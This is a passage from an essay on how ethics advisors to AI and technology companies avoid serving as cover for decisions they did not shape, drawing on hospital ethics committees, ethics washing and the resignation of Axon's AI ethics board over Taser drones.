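- **Usage:** if people used the product half as much, the company should expect about half as many incidents. It should report incidents per million conversations or agent runs as well as the total.
- **Reporting:** if employees stop reporting minor incidents, the count falls and nobody is safer. Good advice can have the opposite effect, because staff who trust the process report more.
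- **Delay:** a company that counts the latest period too soon will miss incidents that nobody has noticed yet, as happened for weeks with the Medicare breach.
- **Definition:** a company can halve its count by deciding that near misses no longer qualify.

Incident counts are also the wrong measure for much moral advice. In the Medicare case, advice to call the agency within 24 hours could not have prevented the breach and would not have reduced the number of later ones. To see whether the advice worked, the company could measure the time between discovering a breach and reaching each organisation it had to notify.

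### Testing advice on frequent decisions

AI companies make some decisions often enough to allow a better test. For example, reviewers at a large chatbot company regularly decide whether a user's messages justify calling the police. Suppose, in another invented example, that they decide 400 borderline cases in three months. The company records each decision, picks 40 cases at random, and sends them to an outside threat-assessment specialist who doesn't know what the reviewers decided. The usual rule for imminent danger still applies.

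If the specialist would have decided 6 of the 40 cases differently, the best estimate is that outside review would change about 15 percent of borderline decisions, or 60 of the 400. With a sample this small, the true share could reasonably be anywhere from about 6 to 30 percent. Managers can't send the specialist only the easy cases, because the company chose the 40 at random. The company also can't claim afterwards that it would have reached the specialist's answer anyway, because it recorded its own decisions first.

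A different decision may not be a better one, so the company could ask a second specialist to choose between the two decisions in each of the six disputed cases, without knowing who made which. If the second specialist sides with the company's reviewers in five of the six, the first may be too quick to call the police, and the company should find out why before it changes its threshold.

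## How advisors avoid lending their names to decisions they did not shape

Advisors who keep a register of their recommendations may find after a year that their advice changed very little. By then the company may have mentioned them in a dozen announcements, and the public may have trusted its decisions more as a result. A legitimizer is an advisor whose presence makes a decision look examined although the advice had no real chance of changing it. Few people intend to become legitimizers, and many of those who did had joined hoping to do some good.

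### From ethical comfort to ethical cover

George Annas, a health lawyer, summarized his complaint about hospitals in the title of a 1991 article, *Ethics committees: from ethical comfort to ethical cover*. A committee that starts by helping people through a hard choice can end up protecting the hospital from blame for it.

*Abstracts of Note* (1992), a journal column edited by Kenneth Iserson, summarises Annas's objection that committees were making decisions about patients for which no individual was responsible. He said the committees had no standard mission, no governing regulations, and no way to be evaluated. He suggested that hospitals might as well call them "risk management" or "liability control" committees, since their main function was to protect the institution. He also disliked how much time they spent on law, which lay members were not trained to practise and which they applied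 without a court's safeguards. He wanted committees to "begin where the law ends" and to leave individual cases to individual consultants.

In the stroke case, suppose the doctors have already arranged to remove the ventilator on Friday morning, and one of them calls the ethics service on Thursday evening so that the chart will show a consultation if the son sues. The consultant may well agree that removing it is acceptable, but an ordinary note would suggest that someone had examined the decision before the doctors made it. The consultant should ask them to postpone the removal and, if they refuse, record both when they decided and when they called.

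Sheryl Feutz-Harter, a nurse and healthcare lawyer, defended the committees in the same year. She argued they could respond faster than courts, keep decisions with the people who normally make them, and make those decisions more systematic. She thought a committee that only advised, and did so "conscientiously and sensitively", faced little risk of liability. But she wanted committees to protect confidentiality, notify everyone involved, let them attend and offer evidence, and make sure someone represented the patient.

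This answers Annas well where a committee meets those conditions, but many don't, since only about a quarter of US hospitals require consultants to notify the patient or surrogate. Protecting the hospital can also protect the patient, for example if fear of a lawsuit makes doctors listen to the family. Annas and Grodin added in 2016 that ethics committees and advance directives have not measurably improved end-of-life care or reduced conflicts over it. That fits the weak results of the trials, but an ethics service can fail to improve care without providing cover for anyone.

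Using individual consultants, as Annas prefers, solves less of the problem at an AI company. It makes someone responsible for the advice, but a respected professor's name in a press release may protect the company from criticism better than an anonymous committee would.

### The charge of ethics washing

Critics of technology companies use the term "ethics washing" for a similar practice, in which a company uses principles, boards and ethical language to look responsible and delay regulation without changing what it does.

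The philosopher Thomas Metzinger accused industry in 2019 of cultivating ethical debates to buy time, after he had served on the European Commission's expert group on AI. He had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as weapons that choose their own human targets. Other members objected, and the final guidelines did not include the red lines. Metzinger still called the guidelines the best in the world on their subject.

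The suspicion hasn't gone away. In PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules.

The legal scholar Elettra Bietti warned in 2020 that such criticism can turn into "ethics bashing", which treats all ethical work in the industry as public relations. Critics need moral reasoning to explain what is wrong with a product. If people assume that anyone who advises a company has sold out, the most careful candidates will decline, leaving the company with those who don't mind the accusation. A company also has little reason to take good advice if critics will call its efforts ethics washing whether or not it does. Critics should therefore say what evidence would change their minds.

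### How advice turns into cover

Advice can become cover in four steps. The table follows them through the case of the chatbot update that encouraged dangerous beliefs.

| Step | What the company does | What an observer could see |
|---|---|---|
| It calls the advisor after deciding | It has already written a general notice to users and booked the date for sending it | The company committed itself publicly before it appointed the advisor, and the plan did not change afterwards |
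| It asks a narrow question | It asks an ethicist whether the notice sounds compassionate, not whether a notice is enough | The announcement describes help with tone or design and never mentions whether to go ahead |
| It names the advisor in the announcement | "We worked closely with leading ethicists, including..." | There are names and titles but no recommendation |
| It binds the advisor to silence | The nondisclosure agreement covers the advice itself | Only the company describes the advice, and the advisor won't say even whether the company followed it |

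Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. A company may have to act within an hour of discovering a danger and consult someone the next day. A narrow question is right for a domain advisor, and an advisor may stay silent to protect a patient. One sign alone is weak evidence, but all four together are hard to explain innocently. The first sign appeared at OpenAI when the company briefed its wellbeing council on adult mode after deciding to proceed, though a leak then made the council's objections public.

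To check whether a company is using an advisor's name as cover for a decision the advisor did not shape, a journalist can ask the company when it first consulted the advisor, what it asked, and whether the advisor may answer the same questions. If the company won't let the advisor answer, it should explain why. The best evidence that a company is not using its advisors as cover is an announcement in which it admits that they disagreed.

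### Axon's AI ethics board

Axon, formerly called Taser, makes stun guns and is the largest supplier of police body cameras in the United States. In April 2018 it created an ethics board to advise it on AI. The board was controversial from the start because Axon was considering adding real-time face recognition to its cameras, as WYSU's *Body Camera Maker Weighs Adding Facial Recognition Technology* (2018) reported. Axon promised to publish the members' names and one or two reports a year on their work, according to Biometric Update.

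Axon's AI ethics board could advise on products but not approve or block them. It eventually had 12 members, including academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. It also had its own staff. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, ran the meetings, did research and drafted the reports, according to its *Reports of the Axon AI Ethics Board*. Barry Friedman, who founded the centre and chaired the board, later said that he and others had been "a little skeptical" of Axon's invitation.

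The Axon AI Ethics Board's first report, in 2019, concluded that face recognition was not yet reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras, and Axon agreed to leave it out. Members also challenged the company's view that it could not control how police used its products, and urged it to make them hard to misuse and easy to audit. Members later credited the board with getting Axon to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media and to support laws on licence plate readers.

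The board was not serving as cover in those years. Axon gave up a feature that its chief executive said police agencies wanted. Public opposition, which was also pushing other technology companies to stop selling face recognition to police, deserves some of the credit. But the board had published its reasons, so anyone could compare its advice with what Axon did.

### The Taser drone

Axon then asked the board about Project ION, a plan to put Tasers on drones that police could use in situations where an officer would otherwise have to fire a gun. Members studied the plan for more than a year. The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school* describes how seriously they took the case for it. Former police officers on the board talked about people who had been shot and might have lived if such a drone had been available.

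On the other side, evidence showed that police already used Tasers on schoolchildren, elderly people and people in handcuffs. Members worried that officers would use force more often if they could do it from a screen. Several members did not trust all of the roughly 18,000 police agencies in the United States with the product, however well Axon designed it.

In May 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against even a limited pilot. Because Axon could go ahead anyway, the board had also worked out safeguards for a pilot. According to the Policing Project, these would have barred Axon from ever releasing a drone with an autonomous weapon, and required officers to try de-escalation and police agencies to get permission from legislators first. Friedman said the board never had a chance to explain its vote to Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive.

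On May 24 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a primary school in Uvalde, Texas. On June 2 Smith announced that Axon would develop Taser drones for schools and other public places. The drones would wait inside the building, and a human operator would launch one when cameras and sensors detected an attack. The Policing Project's *Report on Axon's Project ION* notes that the board had never evaluated this use.

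Friedman told The Markup that he had "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting the board, which its operating principles required (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023). Nine of the 12 members resigned on June 6. They wrote in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that they had always known they were "advisory only" and had stayed when Axon rejected their earlier advice. This time, Axon had skipped the consultation and proposed the kind of constant surveillance they had warned against for years.

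One of the nine, the Chicago community organiser Mecole Jordan-McBride, had voted for the earlier pilot, a limited trial in policing, but thought the school plan "wasn't completely thought through". Her resignation suggests that the dispute was about more than whether to support armed drones.

Smith had a case too. Fortune (2022) quotes him saying that the only workable response to a mass shooter was another armed person, and that schools needed something better. He told the Associated Press that the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). He also argued that a board with power over the company would need more members sympathetic to the police, which would defeat the purpose of having outside critics. That is a reasonable argument against giving the board a veto, but it doesn't explain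 why he couldn't have asked for its opinion before the announcement.

### What Axon has done since

Axon paused the project as the members left. In Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022), the company explained that it had meant to start a conversation. The main events since then are:

- **September 2022:** Axon announced a replacement, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council.
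- **January 2023:** Smith presented new drone technology and partnerships at a company conference. The former members published their reasons for opposing the pilot in Policing Project's *Axon's Project ION* (2023).
- **July 2023:** Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots.
- **December 2025:** Axon began testing face recognition on police body cameras in Edmonton, Canada.
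- **November 2026:** Axon announced a further $1.2 billion investment in the drone maker Skydio, and became its exclusive distributor for public safety in the United States and Canada, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public Safety Distribution Rights* (2026).

The Skydio deal expands a programme for sending drones to emergencies, not for arming them. Axon wrote in its 2022–23 annual report that it had shipped no Taser drones. Axon's *2025 Responsibility Report* (2025) still describes its work on aerial and ground robots as exploration and promises that the robots will never decide on their own to use force. The old board had asked for that safeguard, although Smith's 2022 plan already included a human operator.

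The new council looks weaker than the old board. Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation* calls the council independent, but the council sees only a limited number of early-stage products each year. In 2023 The Markup reported that an Axon executive vice president led the council, and that Axon had apparently removed the old board's reports from its website and published none from the council. The old reports are still available because the Policing Project hosts them. Axon has since published yearly reports on the council's work.

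In the Edmonton trial, about 50 officers wore cameras that could check faces against police watch lists of roughly 7,000 people. The officers did not see the matches, and staff analysed them later at the station. In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Smith (2025) wrote that the technology had become much more accurate since 2019. He also wrote that Axon was proceeding "with insights from" the new council, but did not say what the council had advised. This resembles the third step in the table, though Smith named only the council, not its members.

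In December 2025, Sentinel Colorado reported Friedman's objection that Axon had not published the evidence of improvement. The old board's finding was about the technology at the time, so it did not rule out a later trial. But the public mostly had to rely on Axon's reasons in 2025, whereas it could read an outside group's reasons in 2019.

### Whether resigning achieved more than staying

Resigning probably achieved more in the drone case. Neither the vote nor private pleading had stopped Smith. Axon paused the project only when most of the board left, though it was also facing wider public criticism and might have paused anyway. The former members published a detailed report seven months later, which a strict nondisclosure agreement would have prevented.

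But the pause was temporary, and it bound only Axon. CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* (2026) reported that schools in three states were due to receive drones with pepper spray and strobe lights for use against attackers in the 2026–27 school year. Ryan Calo, a law professor who was one of the nine, told The Markup that "law needs to be a backstop". A law can cover competitors as well as the company that a board can influence.

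By resigning, the members lost their early view of Axon's plans, which had allowed them to warn legislators, police agencies and campaigners about products that did not exist yet. Staying might therefore have achieved more on face recognition. A board with the same members could have demanded Axon's test results before the Edmonton trial and published its own view of them. This assumes that Axon would have consulted the board, although it had just broken a commitment to do so.

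The members might have kept some of both benefits by first suspending their work publicly, giving Axon two weeks to withdraw the announcement and bring the school plan to the board, and resigning if it refused. Axon paused the plan within days, so the board might have survived. But a company could withdraw a plan for two weeks, wait for reporters to lose interest and start again. Friedman said that trust was much of the board's work, and members who no longer trusted Smith had good reason not to try this.

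### The choices open to an advisor

An advisor who refuses the job keeps the company from using their name and stays free to criticise it from outside. But a refusal has little effect on the company if nobody hears about it, so the advisor should explain it in a short letter, for example: "I would advise you on whether to contact these users, but not on the wording of a notice you have already decided to send." The company may then ask for advice on the decision itself. Refusing is the right choice if the company won't say whether the decision is still open.

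**Accepting on conditions** makes sense when the decision is still open but the company has a poor record. The company may break the conditions, as Axon broke its promise to consult, so they work best when the advisor can enforce them alone, for instance by publishing a statement without anyone's permission.

Objecting privately, within the company, lets executives change their minds without embarrassment and lets the advisor keep access to the facts. This is usually the best way to handle a first disagreement. But outsiders will assume that a silent advisor agrees, and the advisor can keep delaying further action because the company might listen at the next meeting. The advisor should therefore put the objection in writing and set a date for an answer.

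Private dissent can also endanger employees who help. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been a contact for an outside evaluator. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), reports that OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information and that they deny sharing anything beyond what their jobs required. Its writers support AI whistleblowers and are not neutral. Whoever is right, an advisor should not quote an employee's warning to managers without the employee's consent.

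**Dissenting publicly while staying** corrects the impression that the advisor agreed and keeps the advisor's seat. The company may respond by sharing less, and staff may worry about what they tell someone who talks to reporters. These risks are smaller if advisors publish reports routinely. Axon expected regular reports from its board, so publishing a critical one was not in itself hostile.

Resigning and publicly explaining why is hard for a company to ignore, especially if several advisors leave together. But an advisor can do it only once and loses access by doing so. Resigning without giving reasons has the same drawbacks and tells the public almost nothing. One rejected recommendation rarely justifies leaving, since an advisor who can't accept being overruled wants a veto. An advisor has better grounds for resigning if the company hid the advice, lied about it or stopped asking for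 it.

### The argument that someone worse will take the seat

People who stay often say that if they left, someone more compliant would replace them. Axon's new council is some evidence for this argument. But the argument is also dangerous, because it can be used to justify staying however badly the company behaves.

Suppose a company consults an advisor on 50 decisions a year. A critical advisor changes five of them, and a compliant replacement would change one. By staying, the critical advisor improves four more decisions than the replacement would, but also lends the other 45 a name that the public trusts more. Staying is worthwhile if most of those 45 are harmless, but it may do more harm than good if even a few are terrible.

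If the advisor can say publicly which decisions she opposed, she still improves the four decisions, and the company can't use her name to defend the terrible ones. So the right to disclose that the company rejected her advice matters more than whether she is brave enough to resign.

An advisor must also decide when to sign a compromise. In 1991, the philosopher Martin Benjamin asked whether people with firm principles could serve on policy bodies without betraying those principles. According to *Abstracts of Note*, he concluded that a compromise can preserve someone's integrity if it follows from the values they hold most deeply and can best defend. In the chatbot case, an advisor who prefers individual messages might sincerely accept a general notice because it will reach people a week sooner. Hoping that the company will hire her again is not a good reason to accept it. If she can't explain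 the compromise to one of the harmed users in her own words, she should write a dissent.

### Conditions to settle before accepting

The rules for publishing a summary protect the advice itself. An advisor also needs terms that protect her name, including in announcements that the company makes before any summary appears. These clauses could go into the terms of reference:

1. **Use of the name.** The company uses the advisor's name, photograph or employer only in wording that she has approved for that occasion. This covers advertisements, investor documents and statements to legislators as well as press releases. If a law or court requires the company to name her, it also supplies her recommendation.
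2. **Unnamed references.** If the company says that it consulted "experts" on a decision, it states what it asked, when it asked, and whether it followed the advice.
3. **Right to disclose a rejection.** Once the company has announced or acted on a decision, the advisor may say publicly whether it consulted her, what she recommended, and whether the company followed the recommendation. She does not reveal personal data or security details. No agreement stops her from criticising the company.
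4. **End date.** The appointment ends on a stated date. Within five working days the company stops presenting her as a current advisor. It keeps her published reports online for at least five years, and she may host copies elsewhere.
5. **Grounds for leaving.** The advisor may resign at any time. The agreement lists events that both sides accept as good reasons, including these:
   - The company announces a decision within her remit without consulting her.
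   - It misdescribes her advice and does not correct the error within three days of her complaint.
   - It punishes an employee for speaking to her.
6. **Statement on leaving.** She may publish her reasons, and the company still pays for the work she has done. If most of a panel resigns, the company does not describe those who remain as the same panel.

Agreeing on the grounds in advance makes it harder for the advisor to keep moving her own limit, and it gives the company fair warning. Under the first ground, Smith would have known on June 1, 2022, that he could lose his board by announcing the school drones, though the members' pleas should have strongly suggested this already.

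Companies will object to the first clause because approving every mention takes time. A fixed description, such as "Dr Lee advised the company from March to June", can cover routine uses, but she still needs to approve anything that connects her with a particular decision. In the chatbot case, the company might propose "We developed our response with guidance from Dr Lee, a leading ethicist." She could instead approve "Dr Lee recommended contacting affected users individually. We decided to send a general notice because our software missed a third of the known cases."

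An advisor who can get only one of these terms should insist on the right to disclose that the company rejected her advice. If the company then uses her name without asking, she can at least correct the record the same day.
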